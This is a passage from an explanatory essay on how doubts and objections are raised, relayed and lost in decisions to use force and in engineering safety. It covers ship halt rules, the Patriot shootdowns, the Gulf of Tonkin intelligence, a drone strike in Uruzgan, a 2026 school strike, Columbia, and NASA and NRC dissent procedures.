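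TADMUS also produced training for officers who had no such display. Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson described the method, which they called STEP, in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998). It has four steps: build a *story* that explains the evidence, *test* it for conflicts and gaps, *evaluate* whether it still makes sense, and *plan* for the possibility that it is wrong. In one exercise, an instructor says that an infallible crystal ball has shown the story to be false, and the officer must explain how it could be. The instructor then rejects that explanation and asks for another.

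Officers also learn when not to stop and think. They first ask whether they have time, whether a mistake would be serious and whether anything about the situation is unusual. If any answer is no, they act on their first assessment.

In tests, naval officers who had taken the training noticed more evidence that conflicted with their assessments, thought of more alternatives, and agreed more often with an expert's assessment. The officers were answering questions about simulated scenarios, which is easier than questioning a story while a superior waits for a decision. The method also makes it easier to explain evidence away, as the crew of Deepwater Horizon did with the "bladder effect".

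### Who may stop a shot

Sometimes the time to act runs out before anyone has settled the objection. The outcome then depends on a rule that someone chose earlier, perhaps without considering objections.

| Rule | What happens if nobody speaks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The decider alone decides | No shot | The decider can ignore a good objection |
| Any operator may call a halt | An ordered shot goes ahead | A mistaken halt lets a real missile through |
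| Two people must agree to fire | No shot | Both may be relying on the same false report |
| The system fires unless stopped | It fires | The operator is distracted, unsure or too slow |

Warships generally leave the decision to fire or hold fire to one person. On Vincennes, the officer who said "possible COMAIR" had no power to delay the launch. This rule makes responsibility clear and avoids arguments about who is in charge, but an order to stop may have to wait for one busy person. In the Gettysburg incident, the battle watch captain gave no such order for almost five minutes.

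Civilian industries and military exercises often let anyone call a halt. In US Air Force training flights, any participant can call "knock it off" and everyone stops manoeuvring. Offshore drilling companies give workers similar authority, but it helps little when workers have accepted a wrong explanation for a problem. Transocean, the drilling contractor on Deepwater Horizon, gave its workers this authority, but work continued after the failed pressure test.

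Nuclear forces require two people to act together. In a US Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. They check that the launch order is genuine but not that the warning behind it was correct, so the rule mainly prevents an unauthorised launch. The Soviet arrangement went further. Podvig considers it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone, and believes the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would have joined him on a conference call. But they would all have been relying on the same warning.

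A crew can estimate how often each halt rule would lead to the wrong decision. In an invented example, three operators judge separately whether an approaching object is a missile. Each operator objects 50% of the time when it is a friendly aircraft and 5% of the time when it is a missile.

| Who can stop the shot | Friendly aircraft spared | Real missiles wrongly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| One named operator | 50% | 5% |
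| Any one of the three | 88% | 14% |
| Any two of the three together | 50% | 0.7% |

If any operator can call a halt, a friendly aircraft is shot down only if all three fail to object, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But the chance that at least one of them wrongly objects to a real missile is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Requiring two objections nearly eliminates wrong halts but spares no more friendly aircraft than a single operator would. If the operators copy each other, all three rows become 50% and 5%.

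Letting any operator halt the firing sequence is less risky if the halt is short. An operator could stop the sequence for ten seconds, after which it would resume unless the decider extended the pause. If the target were a real missile, the halt would usually delay the ship's defence rather than prevent it. This works much better for an aircraft 20 miles away than for a missile seconds from impact, so the ship would need to set a range inside which only the decider can stop the shot.

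In US air-defence doctrine, "cease fire" is an order to stop shooting but let missiles already in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and also to stop the missiles in flight, if possible. An operator who sees that the target is friendly needs to say "hold fire", and has to learn the difference before the watch.

### When an automatic mode makes the choice

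The Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its computer classifies tracks partly by how they move. Crews can require an operator to approve each shot, or let the system fire automatically at anything that meets its criteria unless someone intervenes.

On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its board of inquiry (2004), the battery's display had shown an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, probably because of a power failure the airmen did not know about. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

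The board found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew still made the decision, but the hostile label, the lack of an IFF reply and their training to fire early made it hard for anyone to object.

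The second loss came on 2 April, when Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot's display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers from standby to ready, apparently to prepare. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Someone who doubted the track might reasonably have waited for an order to fire before objecting, but the system did not need one.

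Between those two shootdowns, the pilot of a US F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to him. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. He too was acting on a machine's warning, with little time to find out whose radar it was.

In *Patriot System Performance*, a Defense Science Board task force (2005) credited the system with engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It also found that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than the war that took place. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each missile. Patriot radars therefore had many chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, and even a very small error rate could produce fatal mistakes. The task force recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays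 and training.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the losses for the US Army, warned in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that adding a human supervisor does not solve the problem by itself. People are poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and then taking over at short notice. They need enough practice to understand what the machine is doing and to notice when it is wrong. Witnesses raised the same concern about more recent systems in September 2026, telling Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

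An automatic mode is still the better default in some situations. If a dozen missiles arrive within a minute, a crew that approves each shot will probably fail to intercept some of them. The decider can choose the mode according to the threat and return to manual approval when the attack ends. The crew should announce each change of mode aloud, because operators need to know whether the system will wait or fire if nobody speaks in order to judge how quickly to object.

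### What the law and US policy require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one", or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The treaty's definition of an attack includes violence in defence, so firing in self-defence does not by itself remove these duties.

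An objection does not always trigger the duty to cancel an attack, because "possible airliner" may not make it apparent that the target is civilian. But it bears on the duty to verify. A decider who has a reliable check and time to use it will find it hard to argue that checking was not feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty applies the duty to cancel to the people carrying out an attack as well as to their commanders. Its example is an airman who has orders to fire on troops but finds children on their way to school.

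The article protects civilians, so it would not have covered the military jets that Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries shot at. Most of its detailed rules concern attacks that may affect people or objects on land. For other operations at sea or in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it. The Red Cross committee regards a similar duty to cancel or suspend attacks as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty. However, the US government has criticised the study in which the committee set out that view.

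Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 edition requires that these weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for more input. The interface must show trained operators the weapon's status and give them clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

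The directive exempts some defensive systems from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need. These include systems that protect a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and can step in. A clear display of the automatic mode might have warned the Patriot crew on 2 April, so the directive addresses part of what went wrong. It does not specify how an operator's doubt should reach the person who can stop the system, or how long that person should wait for a check.

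### A sixty-second procedure

The example below is invented and has not been tested as a drill. An unidentified aircraft is 20 nautical miles from a warship and closing at 5.5 miles a minute, roughly the airliner's speed in 1988. The crew needs the captain's approval to fire and keeps the weapons ready throughout.

| Seconds | Step | Example | Miles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | State the objection and the reason | "Captain, 7012 may be an airliner. It's climbing." | 0.7 |
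| 8–12 | Set a deadline | "Checking. I'll decide at 14 miles." | 0.4 |
| 12–32 | Run two checks at once | One operator reads the height twice, ten seconds apart. Another asks a nearby ship, "What do you hold 19 miles north-east of us?" | 1.8 |
| 32–42 | Report each result with its source | "Eleven thousand, now eleven three, my console." "Sides has it climbing on her own radar." | 0.9 |
| 42–52 | Ask for evidence against the leading explanation | "What doesn't fit an attack? What doesn't fit an airliner?" | 0.9 |
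| 52–60 | Decide aloud | "Hold fire on 7012. Keep tracking. Look again at 12 miles." | 0.7 |

The aircraft covers about 5.5 miles during the whole exchange. If the officer's warning on Vincennes had started the exchange at 06:51, it would have ended with the aircraft about 20 miles away, twice the distance by which the captain wanted to have acted. If the objection had come at 12 miles, the exchange would have taken more time than he had.

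The checks also keep two operators from watching other tracks for 20 seconds, which could be dangerous in a battle with several attackers. The call to another ship occupies a radio circuit and depends on someone answering. The captain has to follow the exchange while dealing with everything else, so on a ship in a gun battle, another officer should run the steps and report only the results to the captain.

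The question to the other ship leaves out the suspected identity, because asking "Do you also have an F-14?" invites the listener to repeat what the caller already believes. It refers to the aircraft by position instead of track number, because a track number can move to another aircraft. The second height reading is easier to get and can expose a false report of a descent, but it cannot reveal a faulty altitude sensor. If the ships share their tracks over a data link, the other crew must say whether they are reading their own radar or a copy of the first ship's data.

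If neither check produces an answer, the captain uses the default agreed before the watch. For an aircraft that has not fired and is still outside the last useful firing range, the default could be to hold fire, send another warning and look again two miles later. At the last useful range, the captain has to decide with the evidence available and may override the objection. For a missile that two separate sensors are tracking, the default should be to fire.

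A subsonic cruise missile would cover about ten miles during the full procedure, and a ship may first detect a low-flying one less than about twenty miles away. The crew could shorten the exchange to ten seconds by limiting it to one sentence of objection and one look at a source nobody has used. The missile would travel less than two miles in that time.

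## Passing an objection up the chain and keeping it with the data

A captain can ask an operator what she saw, but a defence secretary on another continent has to depend on the words other people sent or stored. So does a planner who opens a target file years after the analyst who doubted it has moved on. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, in Uruzgan in 2010 and, according to press reports, in Minab in 2026, somebody noticed that the data might be wrong, but the doubt weakened or disappeared before it could stop an attack.

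### Captain Herrick's doubts, 4 August 1964

Three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the US destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964. Two nights later, Maddox and a second destroyer, Turner Joy, reported another attack. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the two ships fired more than 370 shells and reported more than 20 torpedo attacks.

There was no attack on the second night. Robert Hanyok was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001), he used intercepted radio messages to work out that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. Edward Marolda co-wrote the US Navy's official history, which accepted that the attack happened, but he has since changed his mind, according to War History Online's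 *Deep Water, Dark Secrets*.

The evidence from the ships was poor. Contacts came from every direction, stayed on the radar for a few sweeps and vanished. The officer who directed Maddox's guns thought he was aiming at high waves. The sonar picked up what sounded like torpedoes whenever a destroyer turned sharply, because the rudder reflected the noise of the ship's own propellers. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats.

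About an hour after the shooting stopped, Captain John Herrick, the senior officer on the scene, sent a message from Maddox at the highest priority, "flash". He wrote that many of the contacts and torpedoes now seemed doubtful, that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain them, and that nobody on Maddox had seen an enemy vessel. He ended with "Suggest complete evaluation before any further action taken." This was a strong objection because it named the unreliable sensors, gave reasons and proposed a check.

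The table shows his doubts alongside the decisions in Washington. Most of the times come from *Chronology of Events* (1964), a US defence department record dated three weeks later. Its times for the fighting differ from Hanyok's by up to an hour. The destroyers' clocks were 12 hours ahead of Washington's.

| Washington time | The doubt | The decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9:55 a.m. | | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk discuss retaliation |
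| 1:04 to 2:50 p.m. | Herrick sends his message at 1:27; the Pentagon hears part of it by phone at 1:59 | President Lyndon Johnson agrees over lunch to a swift air strike |
| 2:48 p.m. | Herrick writes that the first ambush was genuine and the rest confusing | |
| About 3:00 to 3:30 p.m. | Herrick's first message reaches the Pentagon's command centre | The military chiefs prepare the strike order |
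| 4:08 p.m. | The Pacific commander tells McNamara there is a "slight possibility" of no attack | McNamara continues the preparations |
| 4:47 p.m. | McNamara and the chiefs meet to decide whether an attack took place | The strike order goes out at 4:49 |
| 5:23 p.m. | The Pacific commander says an intercept has removed his doubt | |
| 6:15 to 6:38 p.m. | | Johnson approves the full plan |
| 10:43 p.m. | | The first aircraft take off |

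Officials in Washington were planning retaliation before they received any doubts about the attack. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1964) records McNamara telling Rusk at 9:55 that he was inclined to do more than go after the boats. Nine minutes later, a general at the Pentagon told Honolulu that word had just arrived that the destroyers were under attack. By the time Herrick sent his doubts, officials had spent four hours choosing targets.

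### What the telephone left out

The Pentagon first heard of Herrick's doubt from Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded US forces in the Pacific from Honolulu. *Transcript of Telephone Conversations 4-5 August* shows that at 1:59 Sharp told Lieutenant General David Burchinal, the director of the Joint Staff, about the doubtful contacts, the weather, the sonar operators and the lack of sightings. He left out Herrick's request for a complete evaluation before further action.

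Sharp also added his own comment that none of this detracted from the other destroyer's reports. Nine minutes later, Burchinal asked Sharp whether he was pretty sure there had been a torpedo attack. Sharp answered, "No doubt about that, I think." By then, a request that Washington wait had become a warning that some of the details were wrong.

Herrick's whole message was 40 words long. Sharp could have read it aloud in under 20 seconds, but he summarised it instead. He had several other reports in front of him and believed the attack was real, and his summary reflected that belief. He doesn't seem to have been hiding anything.

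The written message could have corrected the summary, but it took an hour and a half to two hours to reach the Pentagon's command centre, according to the *Chronology*. (The U.S. Naval Institute says it arrived at 1:27, which is when the *Chronology* says Herrick sent it.) Sharp thought too many flash messages had overloaded the circuit, and he told his staff to stop using flash priority. Burchinal had promised to pass the doubt to McNamara, who was at lunch with the president. The *Chronology* lists no call in which he did so before the lunch ended.

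### Herrick's partial reassurance

Herrick then weakened his objection. At 2:48 he reported that he was certain the original ambush was genuine, that witnesses had seen what looked like cockpit lights passing near Maddox, and that he couldn't estimate the number of boats. In another report he had written that the action left "many doubts except for apparent attempted ambush at beginning".

Herrick maintained that something had happened, though much less than the ships had first reported, and he never told Washington that there had been no attack. A decision-maker who took his messages at face value could reasonably have believed there had been an ambush. But Herrick had also proposed searching the area for wreckage in the morning, and a strike at first light would leave no time for that.

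His belief in the ambush was weaker evidence than it seemed. Before the first radar contact, a US listening post had warned him that North Vietnam might be planning an operation against his ships. He told his superiors that a torpedo boat attack was imminent, and he already expected one when contacts appeared. The intercepts behind the warning therefore helped to produce the eyewitness reports, and Washington later used intercepts to confirm those reports.

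At 4:08 McNamara asked Sharp whether there might have been no attack. Sharp said there was a slight possibility and recommended holding the order until they had a definite indication. McNamara replied, sensibly, that the strike was three hours away, that confirmation might take two, and that the pilots could get ready in the meantime.

But McNamara did not wait for the answer before sending the order. The *Chronology of Events* says that he and the chiefs met at 4:47 to "marshal the evidence to overcome lack of a clear and convincing showing" that an attack had occurred. The stated purpose was not to test whether the doubt was right. The strike order went out two minutes later, although Sharp could still hold it back from the carriers.

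The group relied on five points:

- Turner Joy reported that a searchlight had lit her up while automatic weapons fired at her.
- One destroyer had seen cockpit lights.
- An intercept said a North Vietnamese boat had shot at two US aircraft.
- An intercept said North Vietnam had "sacrificed" two boats.
- Sharp had concluded that there was an attack.

The two points about intercepts came from a single NSA translation. Sharp's conclusion wasn't independent either. At 4:40 he was still telling Burchinal that they should not go until they were confident. At 5:23 he said he was satisfied, largely because of the same translation, which he said "pins it down better than anything so far", according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The group either overstated his conclusion, if they counted it before 5:23, or counted the same translation a third time, if they counted it afterwards.

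### How the intercepts outweighed him

The first important intercept led to the warning. A Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, picked up the first part of a North Vietnamese message about three boats and sent out a "Critic", the most urgent kind of intelligence report, which described a possible operation against the destroyers. Hanyok points out that the message named no target. The Vietnamese phrase that the Marines translated as "military operations" can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat could be a voyage.

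A US Navy listening post at San Miguel, in the Philippines, translated the same message as an instruction about refuelling. It sent its version at a lower priority, more than seven hours after the Critic and about two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing. The priority system had delivered the alarming reading at once, and the analysts at San Miguel had no way to attach theirs to the warning already circulating.

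After the attack of 2 August, the Marines had good reason to send a warning. But a warning can justify putting a crew on alert without being good evidence that an attack later took place. The Critic included no note that the Marines had inferred the target.

The second intercept reached Washington while officials were trying to resolve Herrick's doubts. It appeared to be a North Vietnamese report on the battle. San Miguel had already published its own versions, and NSA's differed from them:

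| | San Miguel | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Shot at two, damaged at least one | Shot down two, damaged another |
| North Vietnamese losses | Two "comrades" | Two "ships" |
| Source | Two separate messages | One message |

Hanyok thinks the "comrades" were probably casualties from 2 August. The other message, about aircraft falling into the sea, probably described American flares or illuminating shells fired on the night of 4 August. By joining the two, NSA made an earlier loss look like part of the 4 August battle. The timing was also wrong, because the North Vietnamese had finished preparing the message barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Hanyok argues that someone must have written the original report at about the time the shooting began, or earlier, since it then had to be encrypted and probably relayed.

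The carriers' crews knew they had lost no aircraft that night, so they could have provided an independent check. Officials explained the contradiction by saying that the North Vietnamese had probably mistaken flares for falling planes. That explanation was probably right, but it should have made officials less willing to believe the rest of the message.

Some of the NSA staff were unsure whether the intercept described that night's events. Fewer than ten people were working shifts of 12 to 16 hours in a temporary watch centre, and some of the linguists were barely a year or two out of language school. One linguist recalled that the matching time settled the question, in what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". The staff sent out the translation without mentioning the uncertainty. Ray Cline, a deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), later said his people were told to give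 the facts "with no elaboration on the nature of the evidence".

### Hanyok and the reply from NSA

Hanyok makes two claims that need to be judged separately. The first is that no attack took place on 4 August. On 2 August, US listening posts had heard the North Vietnamese track Maddox, pass on orders and control their boats by radio, but they heard nothing of the kind on 4 August. The boats named in the warning were under repair or towing others. North Vietnam's summary of the fighting, which US listeners intercepted on 6 August, described the battles of 2 and 5 August but mentioned nothing on the 4th.

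Hanyok also claims that NSA staff presented the intercepts in a way that kept officials from getting the full story. By his count, they left nearly 90% of the relevant material out of the later summaries and final report. He thinks they selected what fitted the Navy's account because they wanted to support it, not that they conspired or invented evidence. The U.S. Naval Institute article attributes to him the conclusion that some signals were "falsified", but Hanyok wrote that the material in the summaries was not manufactured.

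Replying in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (NSA, 2005), Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy and records, accepted that there had been no attack but argued that a lack of intercepted orders cannot prove it. That is true, but the lack of intercepts is stronger evidence than his argument suggests, because the same listeners had heard a great deal two days earlier.

Giles made a better case against the claim that NSA misled officials. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him "two comrades" could mean two boats or two men, so at least one doubt about the translation reached the president. Giles also wrote that NSA later reported to other agencies that the boats first named could not have taken part. He defended the Marines' warning as prudent and described the October report, which Hanyok had criticised most, as an internal history. He suggested that the missing Vietnamese text had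 been destroyed during routine record-keeping.

Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, answered that the missing items were numbered, published reports and their attachments, which NSA had kept for other messages from the same days. He also noted that the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had written in 1967 that the original intercepts were still in storage. He pointed out that, with the suspected boats ruled out, NSA guessed in its first summary that other boats from the south were involved, with no intercept to support this. Those boats carried no torpedoes, and by Hanyok's calculation they would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour to reach the destroyers in time.

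Hanyok has the stronger argument about what the summaries contained, though Giles is right that they did not conceal every doubt. The dispute matters less for the air strike than for the congressional vote that followed. NSA issued its first summary at about 9:30 that evening, long after Johnson had approved the strike, so omissions from the summary could hardly have shaped his decision. But Congress still had three days before it voted on the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let Johnson expand the war without asking Congress again.

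Herrick's full message might not have stopped the strike. McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that he would have gone ahead even without the intercepts. Johnson was also running for election against Barry Goldwater, who favoured a tougher policy, and may have felt unable to wait. But Washington had more than nine hours between Herrick's message and the first take-off. By then it was mid-morning in the Gulf, and aircraft could have searched for wreckage. One American pilot died in the raids and North Vietnam captured another.

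### "Children" in Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, a US Predator drone followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. US special forces were operating in the area with Afghan troops and expected an attack because of intercepted radio talk. The vehicles carried civilians, including women and children. US helicopters fired on the vehicles and killed as many as 23 people, according to the US military investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale.

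The commander on the ground relied on several people to relay what the Predator drone's camera showed. Video screeners at a base in Florida watched the video and typed their observations into a chat window. The drone's crew, in Nevada, read the chat and spoke by radio to a controller in Afghanistan, who informed the commander.

The screeners reported at least one child and later two. The transcript of the crew's conversation, which the US military released with the investigation, shows how the word changed:

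1. The crew doubted the report. The pilot asked why the screeners had not said "possible child", and complained that they were quicker to call out children than rifles.
2. The pilot told the controller that the screeners saw two "possible children".
3. The controller asked whether this meant teenagers or toddlers, and the crew described them as adolescents or teenagers.
4. The pilot later reported that the screeners had revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous.

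No single step was obviously false. The pictures were unclear, and the crew was entitled to question what the screeners saw. If the pilot's account was accurate, the screeners themselves had moved towards "adolescent". But the new word removed most of the value of the original observation. Fighters seldom take small children into battle, so a small child is strong evidence that a vehicle is carrying a family, while a teenager might be travelling with a family or with fighters.

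The crew could have preserved the doubt by reporting the disagreement: "The screeners say two children. We think they may be older." The ground commander would have known that people watching the same video disagreed about an important fact, and could have asked for another look. Instead, the crew settled the question among themselves and passed on one answer. They had hours to ask the screeners what they had seen and how sure they were.

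McHale's investigation found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also blamed command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a threat. Several people outside the crew could therefore have told the commander that the threat was in doubt.

### Minab, 2026: a note in another system

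The reported doubt about the school in Minab was years old when the United States struck the building in February 2026. Just Security reported that US intelligence still listed the building as a military target. Iranian authorities said well over a hundred people had died, many of them pupils, though published death tolls differ.

Bloomberg and CNN describe different failures in the handling of the warning, though their accounts could both be true. Bloomberg's sources said the analyst's 2019 note was outside the main targeting database, so a planner could have followed every rule and never seen it. CNN's sources said that warnings about stale data were bypassed, which would mean the system produced a warning and somebody went ahead anyway.

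Linking the two databases would address the failure that Bloomberg describes, but it would do little about people who bypass warnings. That problem would also require a rule that stops them from using a doubtful entry until someone has checked it. These accounts come from unnamed sources, not a published investigation, so nobody outside the government can yet say with confidence which remedy would have saved the school.

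The role of AI is also in dispute. Software that proposes or ranks targets may have moved the site through the process faster than people could recheck it. But the reported error could have happened without AI, since a planner working from a paper list that labeled the school a military building would have made the same mistake. Either way, the outdated entry needed a visible warning that someone had questioned it.

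### A mark that travels with the data

The three cases suggest a procedure with four rules. It is a proposal drawn from the failures, and none of the inquiries tested it.

1. *Pass on the operator's own words.* A person who relays an objection should read or copy it in full, then add any comment separately and under their own name. Sharp could have read out Herrick's message and then said, "My own view is that the attack was real." If the objection is too long to repeat, the relayer should keep three parts: what is in doubt, why, and what the operator wants done. The same rule should apply to software that summarises intelligence, which can drop the word "possible" as easily as a hurried officer.
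2. *Mark the disputed item itself.* The doubt should appear on the track, translation or target entry that it concerns. NSA's translation could have read "two comrades [or ships]", with a note that its link to that night's events was uncertain. On Vincennes, the "F-14" tag on the large screen could have carried a question mark and the words "one reply".
3. *Send the mark wherever the item is copied.* A database should treat the mark as part of the entry, so that nobody can export the location without the doubt. If another system has already copied the entry, it should receive the mark as an update. The Marines' warning about the destroyers would then have gained a line reading "San Miguel reads this as refuelling" on every copy.
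4. *Require a named person to clear the mark before anyone uses the item.* That person should write down what evidence settled the doubt, or state that they are overriding it and why. Someone else's general confidence is not enough. The person who cleared Herrick's doubt would have had to answer his request for a complete evaluation.

For a target like the one in Minab, a mark might look like this (the details are invented):

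> **Site 3381: DISPUTED.** 14 May 2019, imagery analyst: "Wall now separates this building from the base. Looks like a playground. Possible school."
> **To clear:** a second analyst must examine an image less than 30 days old.
> **Cleared by:** nobody.

A later planner can see from the mark which check to make, even if the original analyst has left. The mark also shows that nobody has answered the doubt. If the note were only "verify", the planner would not know what to look for.

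Secrecy makes the third rule harder to apply. An analyst may have learned of the change from a source that most planners aren't allowed to know about. In that case, the entry can keep the mark without the reason and include the name of an office to call. This is less useful than the full note, but it still stops a planner from treating the entry as settled.

A commander in a hurry may clear marks without reading them, or press a junior analyst to do it. At least when there are hours to spare, someone other than the person who wants to use the item should therefore clear the mark. An analyst who believes a superior wrongly removed a mark may need a formal dissent channel. Later reviewers can also examine the record of who cleared each mark.

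A warship's crew may have no time to write any of this down, but they can apply the same rules by voice. Anyone who repeats the identity of a disputed track also repeats the doubt, as in "7012, possible missile, IFF faulty." Repeating the doubt takes about two seconds each time, and an operator who has just come on watch hears it along with the identity. The captain clears the doubt by saying so aloud.

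### The cost of too many marks

If analysts mark everything they are unsure about, planners will soon ignore the marks. Something similar happened to Herrick's message, which had the highest priority on a circuit already full of such messages. Analysts may also add marks to protect themselves from blame, since nobody is likely to punish them for a doubt that proves wrong.

The amount of checking depends on which entries people use. Suppose a database holds 5,000 targets and analysts have marked one in five. If each check takes an hour, checking all 1,000 marked targets would take 1,000 hours. But if planners want to strike only 200 of the targets on the first day, about 40 of those will be marked, and five analysts could check them in eight hours.

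Suppose also that only one mark in 25 points to a real mistake. The 40 checks would then find one or two bad targets, and the other 38 or 39 marks would be false alarms. An analyst who had cleared 30 marks in a row would be tempted to skim the rest. But one of the remaining entries might be a school, and finding it before a planned attack is well worth eight hours of checking.

Delay can also be dangerous. If one of the 40 sites is a launcher about to fire, people could die during an hour's check. The decider may then have to override the mark, giving a name and a reason, or choose a weapon and a time of day that would do less harm if the doubt proved correct. But a fixed building that has been on the list for ten years could probably have been checked earlier.

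Several limits would keep the number of marks manageable. An analyst should have to give a specific reason for a doubt and name a check that could settle it, which excludes vague unease. People who raise the same doubt should add their names and sources to one mark. The database can sort the marks by the harm a mistake would cause, so that a possible school ranks above a possible error in the height of a wall.

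Marks should not expire simply because they are old. A five-year limit would have deleted a doubt from 2019 before the strike in 2026, even though it was still unresolved. Age is a better reason to recheck the target's entry. A rule could mark any target that nobody has reviewed for two years, even if no analyst has objected. That would produce many more marks, so an organisation would have to limit the rule to places where civilians are likely to be, or hire enough people to review the marked targets.

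## Formal dissent procedures and what they achieve

A formal dissent procedure gives staff a written right to disagree with a decision and names someone who must reply. Regulators, engineers and diplomats use these procedures, usually when they have weeks to work with. The procedures are still useful to a ship's crew because they specify who may object, who must answer, and whether to delay the decision, all of which the Vincennes recommendations left open.

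### Columbia and the missing photographs

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. NASA staff saw the impact on film the next day, but the pictures were too poor to show whether the wing was damaged.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), NASA staff made three requests for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, which only the US military could take. The head of the group that studied launch film asked on 17 January. Two more requests followed on 21 January, one from Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage. The next day a manager telephoned the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then stopped the request.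 She had tried to find out who needed the pictures but had not asked the engineers assessing the damage.

Those engineers could not show that the wing had a hole. Their computer model predicted that the foam might have gone through the heat-resistant tiles, but they discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. Nobody had tested the model on debris anywhere near that size. Managers wanted them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but nobody had defined that term for them. The board wrote that the engineers found themselves "having to prove that the situation was unsafe". They could not prove it without the pictures.

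The managers had some grounds for confidence. Foam had come off the tank on 65 of the 79 flights with usable images, and no earlier crew had died because of it. Ham also believed that little could be done about serious damage. But a study for the board concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the crew if managers had known of the damage by about 22 January. The first request for pictures came five days before then, and the later ones came one day before.

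Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal to seek pictures "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained that he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Columbia broke up on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. In a later test, a piece of foam fired at a wing panel made a hole about 16 inches across. Military pictures might have missed such a hole, but asking for them was worthwhile even if the chance of danger was small, because it would have taken little more than some of the crew's time.

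### NASA's procedure since Columbia

NASA now has a procedure for people in Rocha's position. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against NASA's best interests and important enough for higher managers to review. The dissenter can take it through successive levels up to the head of the agency.

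According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the two sides write one memorandum that defines the issue, lists the facts they agree on, and gives each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The memorandum goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* claims that writing a dispute down makes it less personal and often resolves it before it goes any higher. The agency bases this claim on the experience of other programmes but gives no figures.

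When time is short, NASA's project management rules let people present a dissent orally and write it down afterwards. They also let the project manager go ahead "at risk" before the disagreement is settled, but the manager must tell the next level up.

This procedure would have given Rocha a proper way to appeal to someone above his managers. It would also have put his name on the request, so Ham would have known whom to ask. But someone still has to decide to use it, and a manager higher up could have been reassured by the same history of foam strikes.

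### Dissent at a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power stations, has two procedures for dissent. Staff use non-concurrence to object to a draft, and a differing professional opinion to object to a position the agency has already adopted.

Under the NRC's (2020) rules for non-concurrence, an objector must have written, contributed to or reviewed the draft, or have been asked to approve it. They normally have to try informal discussion first. They then give their reasons, the likely effect on the agency's mission and a proposed alternative on a form. If they want a written evaluation, a coordinator summarises the issues and the objector corrects the summary, so that the agency answers the objection they actually made.

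The manager above the person issuing the document has to sign the form, normally before the document goes out. Everyone asked to approve the draft sees the objection, and those who have already agreed can change their minds. However, if the objector later agrees to the document, the official copy does not show that anyone objected. The agency keeps the form, but a reader would have to know to look for it.

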